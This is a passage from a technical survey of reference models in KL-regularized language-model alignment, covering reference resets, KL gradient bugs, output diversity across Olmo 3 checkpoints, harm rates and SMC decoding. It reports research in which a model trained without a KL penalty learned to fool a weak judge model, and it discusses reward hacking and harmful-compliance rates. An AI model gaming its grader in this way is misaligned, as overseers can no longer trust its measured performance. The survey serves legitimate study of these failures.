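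| Qwen2.5 3B, AlpacaFarm | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% |

On summaries, resets produced large gains for three of the four models, and Pythia 1B with resets beat Pythia 2.8B with a fixed reference. On AlpacaFarm, resets helped one model by half a point and hurt the other two. These runs were short, at 500 or 1,000 steps with early stopping. With one reset every 200 steps, a 500-step run can include at most two.

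For the 1.5B model on AlpacaFarm, Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole pipeline from supervised fine-tuning onwards three times. The fixed reference scored 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%, and resets scored 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4%. Resets scored higher only in the repetition with the most accurate reward model, which counts against the idea that they make up for a weak one.

The most informative summarization experiment compares resetting the reference with using a smaller β. Since i rounds with resets at β have the same ideal result as one run at β/i, a low enough fixed β should match the resets. For Pythia 1B, no fixed value did. A schedule that kept the original reference and divided β by the current round number, which gives the same ideal target as the resets at every point, beat any constant β but still fell short of the resets.

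### Why resets might help

If the ideal target is the same, the advantage has to come from how training gets there. Ackermann and colleagues attribute it to flat maxima, where small changes to the model's weights barely change the reward. Training past the point where the reward levels off tends to reach such maxima, and resetting the reference lets the developer do this several times.

The link to reward hacking runs through pairs of similar outputs. At a flat maximum, they argue, a small change to an output also changes its proxy reward only a little. If the true reward varies smoothly, two similar outputs deserve similar scores. A large gap between their proxy rewards must then be an error in the reward model, and a flat maximum produces fewer such pairs. They turn this into a bound. Suppose that two outputs sampled from the model have a probability P of lying within a distance δ of each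 other while their proxy rewards differ by more than K, and that the true reward can change by at most Lδ over that distance. The reward model's loss on comparisons of the model's outputs then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² P

With K = 3, Lδ = 1 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.01. For scale, random guessing would give a reward model a loss of 0.69.

The measurements fit this explanation. In a run with Pythia 1B, the size of the gradient jumped after each reset while the reward climbed. The size of the gradient then fell, along with the sharpness of the maximum and the reward model's error. Longer intervals between resets also gave better results, though 400-step intervals took too much compute to be practical. The best support is that directly penalizing the size of the gradient, with no reference, beat both kinds of reference on AlpacaFarm, scoring 18.5%,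 29.2% and 59.2% for the three model sizes.

The bound's assumptions fit language models poorly, however. The proof assumes that the model samples outputs in a continuous space from a normal distribution with a fixed spread. It also requires a proxy reward that is smooth in that space and a distance under which the true reward changes gradually. A language model's outputs are discrete, and in mathematics changing a single digit can make a right answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also note that the argument covers only sharp errors. If a reward model overrates a broad class of bad answers, a preference for flat maxima could lead training toward those answers.

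A simpler explanation, which they offer for the schedule's failure, is that after a reset the penalty holds the model near the good region it has just found, while a weaker penalty toward the original reference lets it leave that region. This explanation doesn't depend on a theory of flatness, and it applies to any training run that stops short of its optimum.

### What the code actually penalizes

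The comparison between resets and a smaller β also depends on how the software computes the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues used the standard estimate in TRL, a popular training library, and added it to the loss, not to the reward. GRPO code usually estimates the penalty at each sampled token as

π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

Averaged over samples from π, this expression equals D_KL(π ‖ π_ref). But when the code differentiates it and treats the samples as fixed, the logarithm's contribution averages to zero and the ratio's averages to −Σ π_ref ∇log π, which is the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, D_KL(π_ref ‖ π). The code therefore logs the intended penalty, but training minimizes a different one. This fits the earlier finding by Shah and colleagues that most common implementations get the gradient wrong.

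The β/i equivalence holds only for the intended direction of the KL penalty. In the three-output example, treated as a single choice, two rounds at β = 1 and one round at β = 0.5 both give output C a probability of 0.71. With the opposite penalty, two rounds give 0.78 and the single round gives 0.74. The gap is small in this example and probably does not account for the 16 points that Pythia 1B gained from resets, but it means the two procedures would not have had identical targets even in theory.

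Comparisons across papers are less reliable still, because methods apply the reference differently and β can't be interpreted without the reward's scale. DPO has no sampled penalty, so the reference enters its loss exactly. In their PPO experiments, Cha and Cho subtract β log(π/π_ref) from the reward, which gives the intended gradient. They set β to 0.7 in an experiment whose rewards reach 8.46, where the optimal policy's odds between two outputs can differ from the reference's by a factor of about 180,000. With rewards between 0 and 1, the same β could change the odds by a factor of about 4.

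### References that have lost behaviours

*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* compares aligning a large model before distillation with aligning the small model after it. Developers often use the second order. Cha and Cho instead propose aligning the large model and then distilling it, so that the reference during alignment still covers rare behaviours.

Their controlled experiment replaced text with points in a plane. The true distribution had eight clusters on a three-by-three grid with the centre missing. A broad model with six clusters learned from it, and distillation shrank the broad model to four or three clusters, which could remove the one that carried the reward. They then ran PPO, GRPO and DPO from both the broad and the distilled models, 20 times per setting. Aligning the broad model first gave higher reward and samples closer to the target cluster in nearly every setting,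 mostly with less variation between runs. Before alignment, the three-cluster distilled model had fewer than half as many samples in the highest-reward region as the broad model.

The difficulty of the distilled model's task depends on whether the reference still has the target cluster. The reward is 10 exp(−2d²), where d is the distance from the target's centre, so a point one grid step away (1.5 units) earns about 0.1. If the reference lacks the target cluster and its nearest cluster is one step away, moving to the target adds at least 22.5 nats of KL divergence and gains about 8 points of reward. The move therefore improves the regularized objective only if β is below roughly 0.35. If the reference still has the target as one of six equal clusters, concentrating on it adds log 6, or 1.8 nats.

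A log probability ratio of 22.5 nats is a probability ratio of about one in six billion. That is a far more complete loss than when preference training makes an answer a hundred or a thousand times rarer, so the experiment shows an extreme case of the mechanism.

The language-model version used the SmolLM2 family. Cha and Cho treated the pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter model as the true distribution, trained a 360-million-parameter model on its text as the broad reference, and distilled that into a 135-million-parameter model as the narrow one. All the text continued the single prompt "The". The reward was the probability under another 135-million-parameter model, distilled from the broad reference at a low sampling temperature. With three seeds, aligning first gave higher reward and better target precision under both PPO and DPO. Overall recall, which measures coverage of the true distribution,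 was better under PPO but slightly worse under DPO.

These results are weak evidence about rare behaviours, because the target contained none. Low-temperature distillation keeps the outputs a model already makes most probable, so the reward favoured the broad reference's common outputs. The broad reference was also the target's teacher, which favoured it from the start. The two orders of aligning and distilling differ in the reference, the starting model and the size of the model under training. The results support aligning before distilling for this family of small models, but they don't show how much of the advantage came from the reference.

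Cha and Cho also argue that DPO's gradient vanishes on pairs whose preferred answer is very rare under the reference. Their calculation assumes that the trained model already gives the two answers about equal probability, but training in their experiments starts at the reference. The gradient therefore shrinks only later, as in the earlier example of an answer 10,000 times less probable than its rival. The claim would hold from the first step if the starting model differed from its reference, as in the experiments of Liu and colleagues.

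### Training without a reference

Liu and colleagues removed the reference from DPO by dropping its scores from the loss. The Mistral model's best score was then 12.84, against 16.25 with the supervised reference, and its answers averaged 745 tokens instead of 359. They also tried a reference that scores each answer without the prompt. The model trained with it scored 13.63, and its answers averaged 389 tokens. This reference was enough to control length, but not to match the score achieved with the ordinary one.

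The reference did not prevent every extreme change. As β fell, DPO further lowered the probability of the end-of-answer token, so answers grew longer than the supervised model's average of 205 tokens. A penalty on the distance between whole answers still allows very large changes to a few tokens.

How much a reference helps in reinforcement learning depends heavily on the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained instruct versions of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the starting model as the reference. When a rule checked the answers, the KL penalty made little difference to the 1.5-billion-parameter model (72.4% correct with it, 72.9% without) and lowered the 0.5-billion model's accuracy by about eight points. They then replaced the rule with a weak language model as the judge. Without the penalty, the larger model learned to fool the judge, and its true accuracy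 fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With the penalty, it rose to 55.5%. They did not tune β for these runs, so the eight-point drop may overstate the harm from the penalty.

### Pretrained and supervised starting points

The Trust Region DPO runs above also show the effect of changing the starting model. With ordinary DPO, the supervised Mistral-7B scored 22.6 and Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 35.1, while the corresponding Llama-3-8B models scored 24.3 and 40.9. These gaps of 12.5 and 16.6 points are three to four times what changing the reference alone produced in the experiments described earlier. But each model also served as its own reference, so the starting point and the reference changed together. Much of the gap existed before DPO. Liu and colleagues found that Mistral-Instruct scores 13 points more than a supervised Mistral-7B trained on similar data, which suggests that DPO improved both models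 by about the same amount.

Yuan and colleagues did supervised fine-tuning before DPO in every run of their "Base setting", so despite the name, they did not test a pretrained reference.

Some of the Olmo runs mentioned earlier applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. None of the Olmo runs had a KL penalty, so they are evidence only about the starting point.

An experiment that isolates the effect of a pretrained reference would start from the supervised model and penalize its distance from the pretrained one. None of the experiments here does this. In theory, it might work poorly because the supervised model already differs from the pretrained one in format and style, so the penalty would work against supervised fine-tuning from the first step. If the two differ by an average of 0.1 nats per token, a 300-token answer starts with a penalty of 30β. That is 0.3 points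 of reward at β = 0.01 and 30 points at β = 1, so the outcome would depend on β even more than it does with the usual reference.

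## What pretrained, supervised and aligned checkpoints actually produce

KL-regularized alignment starts from the reference model's probabilities, so samples from a checkpoint show what it would contribute as a reference before any further training. Comparisons between checkpoints are cleanest within one model family, because unrelated models also differ in size and pretraining text. The open Olmo 3 models allow such a comparison for output variety. The evidence on harmful outputs comes from several unrelated models and is much less complete.

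### Measuring variety

For *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras sampled 16 answers to each prompt from the 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters. Their 15 tasks include summaries, mathematics, code, stories and questions about contested values, mostly with 500 prompts each. They removed any written reasoning first, so the results cover only the final answers.

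Their main measure uses a separate embedding model, which turns each answer into a vector so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The semantic diversity of a set of answers is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

D = 1 − (average of cos(e_i, e_j) over all pairs i < j)

It is 0 when all the answers are identical and close to 1 when they are unrelated. A second measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many different answers the 16 amount to:

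V = exp( −Σ_i λ_i log λ_i )

The λ_i are the eigenvalues of the 16-by-16 table of similarities, divided by 16. Sixteen identical answers score 1, two unrelated groups of eight identical answers score 2, and sixteen unrelated answers score 16.

It helps to read D and V together, because sets with the same average distance can look quite different. If 15 of 16 answers are identical and the other is unrelated, D is 0.125 and V is 1.3. If every pair is slightly different, with a similarity of 0.88, D is 0.12 and V is 1.9. The finished Olmo 3 models average about 0.12 and 1.8, so their typical output is closer to 16 variations on one answer than to 15 copies and an outlier. The Vendi score uses the same embeddings as D, so it isn't an independent check.

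Of the other two measures, one counts distinct word sequences, corrected for length, and the other uses a classifier to judge whether answers imply or contradict each other. Mutual implication scores 0, neutrality scores 1 and contradiction scores higher.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Average semantic diversity fell from 0.32 in the pretrained model to 0.12 in Think, the finished reasoning model, and 0.11 in Instruct, the finished chat model. The table shows each stage's change as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

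| Stage | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero (six models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 | none |
| DPO | −4 | −23 | none |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Diversity kept at the end | 38 | 34 | 93 |

Both lines used the same three methods, so Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different paths to the training data. Think's supervised stage used about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's supervised stage started from the supervised Think model, used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the data, because the two supervised stages started from different models, but it shows that fine-tuning can widen the range of a model's outputs as well as narrow it.

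The outputs of a supervised reference can therefore be diverse or narrow. In the Instruct line, the supervised model kept 62% of the original diversity and the aligned model 34%, so the choice between them affects how varied the reference is. In the Think line both kept 38%, so going back from the aligned model to the supervised one would add no variety on average.

RL-Zero, which applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, kept most of its variety, partly because it changed the model little outside the tasks it rewarded. A GPT-4.1 mini judge preferred the RL-Zero models' stories to the pretrained model's about half the time, as one would expect if the stories were much the same. The 93% average includes some large losses. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, variety fell from 0.32 to between 0.16 and 0.18 in three of the six models and hardly changed in the other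 three. The RL-Zero models got only 50–61% of GSM8K questions right at the first attempt, against 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

The largest losses came on XSum, a summarization task, where Think kept 20% of the pretrained model's diversity and Instruct kept 18%. Both models kept 22% on PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics, where variety is valuable in itself. The logic measure gives a slightly different result on PRISM, with 1.09 for the pretrained model, 1.04 for Think and 0.95 for Instruct. Think's answers still contradicted each other on balance, but the measure can't distinguish a real range of opinions from incoherence.

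On story prompts, semantic diversity in Think fell from 0.54 to 0.20, but the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A developer who counted only distinct phrases would conclude that post-training had made the stories more varied. The judge preferred the finished models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time, so the loss of variety came with a large gain in quality.

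Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering causes the narrowing. They made the Think models skip the reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning block, and report that diversity did not recover on any task. However, their figures show an exception for summaries. Diversity rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on Reddit posts, close to the pretrained model's 0.35, and from 0.09 to 0.22 on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Quality fell sharply on both, with Think's win rate against reference summaries dropping from 38% to 12.5% on the Reddit posts and from 98% to 50% on the news articles. On the other tasks diversity did not recover, so the narrowing there seems to come from the weights rather than the reasoning step.

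### Wrong answers removed, right answers lost

Some of the lost diversity was mistakes. A model that gives ten different wrong answers to a sum is more diverse than one that always gives the right answer, but that extra diversity isn't useful. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity again on six tasks with checkable answers, counting only the correct ones. The table compares the pretrained model with the finished Instruct model. Its last column is the drop in diversity among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers.

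| Task | Correct answers | Diversity, all answers | Diversity, correct answers | Share of the drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 52% → 80% | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MATH, algebra | 48% → 71% | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| MATH, geometry | 23% → 43% | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 45% → 82% | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
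| MBPP (short programs) | 19% → 38% | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 18% → 81% | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

By this calculation, removing errors explains about a third of the loss in mathematics, little of it in instruction following and nearly all of it on HumanEval. Karouzos and colleagues quote the share that removing errors does not explain, and their figures are mostly somewhat lower than the ones calculated here: 83% for IFEval, 57–64% for mathematics and under 10% for HumanEval. For MBPP they quote 38%, but their table implies 62%.

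Comparisons among correct answers also have a selection problem. A prompt counts only if the model answered it correctly at least twice in 16 attempts, so the pretrained model's figures come from the problems it solves more often. The HumanEval row therefore deserves little weight. The pretrained model solved only about 23 of the 164 problems (14%) within 16 attempts, and the two tables that give its success rate per attempt disagree (1.6% in one, 18% in the other).

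The narrowing among correct answers matters most in a reference because, by the ratio rule, no accurate pass/fail reward can undo it. Wrong answers matter less, since tilting by such a reward lowers their probability anyway.

### Which correct answers each checkpoint can reach

The share of problems a model solves in at least one of its 16 attempts is a better measure of coverage than diversity, which doesn't show whether the model can produce the desired answer.

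| Task | Pretrained | Instruct line, supervised | Instruct, finished | Think, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, algebra | 75.6% | 83.2% | 81.2% | 78.8% |
| MATH, geometry | 50.3% | 61.0% | 63.3% | 59.7% |
| IFEval | 74.1% | 90.6% | 89.3% | 91.7% |
| MBPP | 54.0% | 54.8% | 53.2% | 58.0% |
| HumanEval | 14.0% | 96.3% | 98.2% | 95.7% |
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | 61.0% | 73.6% | 76.2% | 65.5% |
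| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 28.5% | 24.0% | 19.6% | 19.3% |

The supervised and aligned checkpoints usually cover correct answers better than the pretrained model, even though their outputs are much less varied. Most of the gain came from supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages added little or reduced it. On GSM8K, every model found the right answer within 16 attempts for 94–97% of questions, including the pretrained model, which was right only 56% of the time on its first attempt.

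On HumanEval, coverage depends heavily on how a model responds to a prompt. One RL-Zero model, trained on code for longer than the others, solved 89.6% of the problems within 16 attempts without any supervised fine-tuning. The pretrained model probably had much of the ability already but rarely responded to these prompts with a working program. This is still poor coverage under the KL penalty, which depends on the probability of the correct program, whatever the reason it is low. Some of the supervised models' advantage may also come from memorization, since between 21% and 30% of the text in HumanEval's problems matched 13-word sequences in the data used for the two supervised stages.

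TruthfulQA is the exception to the pattern. Its questions invite popular misconceptions, and the pretrained model gave at least one true answer in 16 attempts more often than either finished model. For nearly every model, the most common of the 16 answers was correct less often than a single attempt, because it was often the misconception.

Repeated sampling also helps a model much more when its outputs are varied. On GSM8K, voting (taking the most common answer) raised the pretrained model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points. Think had little room left to improve, but a gap also appeared between models that started with similar accuracy. On MATH algebra, an RL-Zero model and Think without its reasoning both started at about 49%. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were twice as diverse, and 7 for Think without its reasoning.

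Sixteen samples will usually miss an answer that a checkpoint gives 1% of the time, so that checkpoint could look the same here as one that never gives the answer.

The sampling temperature is a more serious limitation for using these results as evidence about references. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, which sharpens the next-token probabilities. For example, it turns odds of 4 to 1 between two tokens into 10 to 1. The KL penalty normally uses the unsharpened probabilities, so each checkpoint is broader as a reference than these tables suggest. They also tested the pretrained model at its recommended temperature of 1.0. Its diversity was 0.37 at 1.0 and 0.32 at 0.6, a small difference compared with the losses from post-training. They did not repeat this check for the other checkpoints.

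### Is the pretrained model already narrow?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that post-training mostly exposes a narrowness that pretraining has already created. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions, at a temperature of 1.0, from Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Tülu 3 models with 8 and 70 billion. After supervised fine-tuning, the answers to most questions already had an average similarity above 0.7, and DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly. The ranking of questions by how similar their answers were also changed little from stage to stage, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99.

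This result agrees with the 23 points that the Olmo 3 Instruct line lost from DPO once one compares similar prompts. On the four most open-ended tasks that Karouzos and colleagues used (general instructions, stories, contested topics and real user requests), the Instruct line lost an average of 56 points from supervised fine-tuning and only 9 from DPO. Most of the loss from DPO was on summaries, mathematics, code prediction and TruthfulQA. Fortier and colleagues chose questions that were already known to produce uniform answers, so their results provide little evidence about those other tasks.

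The first comparison left out the pretrained models, which can't easily answer questions in the same format. To find out where the uniformity comes from, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five topics they planned to test. When asked for a metaphor about time, nostalgia, doubt or language, the tuned model clearly favoured one image for each, a preference it could not have learned from the fine-tuning data. Its metaphors for hope, the fifth topic, were more evenly spread.

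Fortier and colleagues then added one example for each test topic to the training data. When the example used the image the model already produced most often, that image appeared in 48–92% of 100 samples. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in 1–12%. When it used an invented comparison with food, such as time as a sandwich, the model didn't adopt the comparison and continued to produce its usual images. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify an existing preference but can't introduce one.

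Their follow-up weakens the second half of that claim. Five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor in a training set of about a thousand examples were enough to teach the model that metaphor. Commercial training sets have millions of examples and probably repeat some ideas far more often. The first half also gives fine-tuning a larger role in the narrowing than the word "reveal" suggests, since a single example was enough to strengthen a favourite.

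With a plain prompt, the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help.", 87% of its metaphors for time used a river. With the same prompt, 85% of the metaphors from pretrained Olmo 3 and 76% of those from pretrained Qwen3 used a thief. On other topics, the most common metaphor made up a smaller share, between 16% and 56%.

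One possible explanation is that the pretrained model imitates many kinds of writer, only some of whom write like an assistant. Suppose 20% of its metaphors for time are assistant-like, and 87% of those compare time to a river, as do 10% of the rest. The river then appears in about 25% of all samples. Post-training that only made every answer assistant-like would raise this to 87%, without changing how assistants write. However, the favourite image sometimes changed between the pretrained and finished Llama models, so the shift to assistant-like text does not fully explain the difference.

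KL-regularized training evaluates the reference on the training prompts, in the training format. If that format elicits assistant-like behavior from a pretrained model, the pretrained reference will be less varied than its freely written text suggests. A developer could easily check this by sampling the pretrained model on the training prompts before choosing it for its variety. The metaphor results cover only five topics, and the fine-tuning experiments used a single model, so the size of the effect on other prompts is uncertain.

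### Harm rates at different stages

Pretrained models differ widely in how readily they produce harmful text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, some on ordinary web text and some on text they had reworked for safety. They tested the models on harmful requests rewritten as passages to complete, since pretrained models don't reliably follow instructions. The ordinary model produced unsafe completions 44% of the time and the safety-pretrained one 11%. By the odds rule, tilting the ordinary model would require an extra reward gap of 1.85β between harmless and harmful outputs to make up that difference.

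Removing harmful text from the pretraining data did not by itself make the model safer. In a separate test, described below, the model pretrained only on text with the best safety score was unsafe slightly more often (43.8%) than the one trained on everything (38.8%). Rewriting harmful passages with context and warnings lowered the rate to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding essays on why such content is harmful lowered it to 20.0%. Tagging unsafe passages in the pretraining text lowered it to about 8%.

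These figures come from models that had been through two more rounds of supervised training. The first mixed general instructions with examples of refusals, and after it all the models had low rates on four sets of harmful requests. The second fine-tuned them on GSM8K, which has no harmful content. Maini and colleagues describe the rates after the first round as near zero, but they also report that the second nearly quadrupled the ordinary model's rate to 38.8%, so it must have been around 10% before. The safety-pretrained models' rates rose only slightly.

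The second round had no KL penalty. A penalty against the safety-tuned model might have prevented some of the rise, but it would have acted only on the mathematics prompts. Maini and colleagues also cite work by Qi and colleagues suggesting that safety training changes little beyond the first few tokens of a response, so a pretrained and an aligned model probably differ most in those tokens.

The harm rate of a supervised model also depends heavily on the choice of requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 general examples and 256 refusals. The refusals either opened with a stock apology and then explained the reason, or gave only the explanation. The table shows how often two of these models complied with harmful requests and how often they answered the harmless questions in XSTest, which are worded to sound dangerous.

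| Model and type of refusal in training | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HarmBench | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, apology and explanation | 2% | 11% | 25% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, explanation only | 2% | 8% | 25% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B, apology and explanation | 1% | 6% | 21% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B, explanation only | 4% | 5% | 20% | 75% |

The first Llama model complied with 2% of the requests in AdvBench and 25% of those in HarmBench. Under the odds rule, that is a difference of 2.8β, more than the difference between the ordinary and the safety-pretrained models above. A developer comparing two candidate references therefore has to test both on the same requests. These were small research models, and commercial safety training uses far more data, but the results show that a supervised model with some safety training can still comply with a fifth or more of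 the requests in a difficult benchmark.

The last column, the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions each model answered, also matters when choosing a reference. The first Llama model answered only 39% of them, and its refusals would carry over into any model that used it as a reference, unless the new reward favoured answering. Dropping the stock apology from the training data nearly doubled that share without raising compliance on any of the three harmful sets. So a supervised reference's harm rate doesn't determine how many harmless questions it refuses.

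### Refusal and inability

A low harm rate can also mean that a model can't do what the request asks. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues gave 500 harmful prompts in Hausa to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a released chat model. The model refused all of them, according to Google's Gemini, which served as an automated judge. Gemini rated 96.2% of those refusals as poor Hausa. On harmless Hausa prompts, the model scored 0.26 out of 1 for helpfulness. Lemofouet and colleagues found that it often failed to engage with the prompt at all.

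They then added supervised fine-tuning, and DPO after that. The refusal rate stayed at 100% in all four tuned versions, so it couldn't distinguish between them, although other measures changed a great deal. Supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 hand-corrected examples, for instance, made the model refuse 40.5% of harmless prompts, and DPO cut that to 11%. (They call the untuned model their "base", but it had already been through post-training, so the comparison contains no pretrained model.)

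A reference model's lack of skill is a poor safeguard against harmful output. If a harmful output is rare only because the model writes bad Hausa, it becomes more common as soon as training improves the model's Hausa, unless the reward separately penalizes harm. The same caution applies to small pretrained models. The 1.7-billion-parameter models above may have produced harmful text that was too incompetent to be useful, and a larger model with the same 44% rate would be more dangerous.

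### An average rate is not a harmful tail

The odds rule requires the reference's probability of a harmful response to each prompt. But a benchmark reports an average over many prompts, and models with the same average can change very differently under the same tilt.

Suppose two reference models each give harmful answers 2% of the time. Model A has a 2% chance of doing so on every prompt. Model B has a 99% chance on about one prompt in 50 and a one-in-a-million chance on the rest.

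| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rate before the tilt | 2% | 2% |
| After a tilt against harm (Δ/β = 3) | 0.10% | 1.7% |
| After a tilt towards harm (Δ/β = −3) | 29% | 2.0% |
| Chance of a harmful answer in 100 tries on a typical prompt | 87% | 0.01% |

Model B's failures come from prompts where it nearly always complies, and it still complies with those 83% of the time after a tilt that divides the odds of compliance by 20. Model A improves far more than Model B under a good reward and worsens far more under a bad one. A user who can ask the same question many times would also get a harmful answer from Model A on nearly any subject.

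Most benchmark results can't distinguish the two cases. Kim and Kim used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so produces one fixed answer per prompt. If a model would open with a refusal 70% of the time when sampled and otherwise comply, greedy decoding produces only the refusal. It can also overstate harm when compliance is only slightly more likely than refusal.

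One random sample per prompt would estimate the average harm rate correctly but would not measure the tail for any single prompt. In the Hausa test, 500 refusals out of 500 put the average harm rate below about 0.6% with 95% confidence, if the judge is reliable and the prompts are treated as a random selection. Those refusals put almost no limit on the tail for any one prompt, because a model that complies with a prompt 90% of the time still refuses it once in ten. Showing with the same confidence that the tail for one prompt is below 0.1%, the value used earlier for an aligned reference, would take about 3,000 sampled answers to that prompt, none of them harmful.

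The judge would also have to be accurate enough to measure a tail this small. Kim and Kim validated their judge, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on 120 examples, half of them refusals. Even if it had classified all 60 refusals correctly, its true rate of mistaking refusals for compliance could still be as high as 5%, which is 50 times the size of the tail.

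## Decoding experiments and the model they sample from

Decoding methods leave a model's weights unchanged, so researchers can replace the reference without retraining. Comparing references therefore takes less compute in decoding than in any other setting.

### Extend, weight, resample

As the first section explained, a developer can target a tilt of one model while drawing answers from another, the proposal q, by weighting each finished answer by π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/q(y). If the weighting happens only at the end, most of the computation goes into answers that went wrong within a few tokens. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) weights answers as they grow. It keeps a set of unfinished answers, called particles, and repeats three steps until all of them are complete:

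1. Extend. Add a token, or a block of tokens, from the proposal to each particle.
2. Weight. Give each particle the weight w_t = [π_ref(s_t | s_<t) / q(s_t | s_<t)] × [ψ(s_≤t) / ψ(s_<t)].
3. Resample. Draw a new set of particles from the old one, with replacement and in proportion to the weights, and start again with equal weights.

Here s_t is the new token, s_<t is the text before it, and ψ is a score for unfinished text, which Zhao and colleagues call a twist function. At the last token, exp(r/β) replaces ψ. Multiplying the weights from all the steps cancels every intermediate ψ and leaves π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/q(y). A poor ψ therefore wastes particles but doesn't change the target.

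The best ψ for an unfinished answer is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's possible completions, weighted by their probabilities. In the three-output example from the first section, suppose B and C begin with the same token. The reference gives that token a probability of 0.3 and then continues to B two-thirds of the time. At β = 1, the best ψ is 1 for the start of A and (2/3) × 2.72 + (1/3) × 7.39 = 4.28 for the shared start. The chat model used as the proposal begins with A 10% of the time, so the weights after one token are 0.7/0.1 = 7.0 for A and (0.3/0.9) × 4.28 = 1.43 for the shared start. Out of ten particles, on average one starts with A and nine with the shared token. Resampling then gives A 7.0/(7.0 + 9 × 1.43), or 35%, of the particles, which matches its probability under the tilt.

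The ideal scores depend on the reference. If a developer trains ψ on completions written by a chat model and uses it to tilt a pretrained one, the scores will be off wherever the two models would continue differently. Zhu and Lu (2026) prove in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* that without scores for unfinished answers, the computation needed for sampling can grow exponentially with the number of reasoning steps T. With scores, it grows only polynomially if the error at each step is at most of order 1/T. They measure the error by comparing an unfinished answer's score with the average score after the reference model writes one more step.

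Zhao and colleagues tested the method on small pretrained models, mainly TinyStories-33M, which writes children's stories. In one test, the target was the model's own distribution restricted to stories that a classifier rated over 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one such story by plain sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws. Weighting finished stories generally found none. SMC with learned scores and the pretrained model as the proposal eventually came close to the exact target. When they also used the learned scores to adjust the proposal, they needed orders of magnitude fewer particles.

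On a similar task, a model trained by PPO towards the same target came closer to the target than the adjusted proposal was in the direction of KL that PPO minimizes (0.98 nats against 1.11). It was further away in the other direction (1.32 against 1.07), which penalizes leaving out parts of the target. Decoding therefore covered the tilted distribution slightly better than training did, at least for this very small model.

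### Drawing from one model to represent another

The weights make any proposal valid in the limit of many samples, but a proposal further from the target needs more of them. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted draws that would be about as informative. Dividing it by the actual number of draws gives the square of the average weight divided by the average squared weight.

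Suppose the reference is the pretrained model, with a 40% harm rate, and the samples come from the aligned model, with a 0.1% rate. We again assume that the two models differ only in how they divide probability between harmful and harmless outputs. Without a reward, a harmful draw has a weight of 0.4/0.001 = 400 and a harmless one has 0.6/0.999 = 0.60. The average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 160.4, so the effective sample size is 0.6% of the number of draws. A tilt of Δ/β = 3 divides the harmful weight by 20, which raises the effective sample size to 51%. Drawing from the pretrained model with the same tilt gives 64%.

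| Tilt of the pretrained reference | Target's harm rate | Drawing from the pretrained model | Drawing from the supervised model | Drawing from the aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 100% | 50% | 0.6% |
| Δ/β = 3 | 3.2% | 64% | 95% | 51% |
| Δ/β = 6.5 | 0.1% | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Δ/β = −3 (the reward favours harm) | 93% | 46% | 12% | 0.1% |

The aligned model becomes a better proposal than the pretrained model once Δ/β exceeds about 3.25, and at 6.5 the tilted pretrained model and the aligned model coincide. In the second row, the supervised model is the best proposal because the weights depend on ratios of probabilities. Its 10% harm rate is about three times the target's 3.2%, while the pretrained model's rate is about 12 times the target's and the aligned model's is about 1/32 of it.

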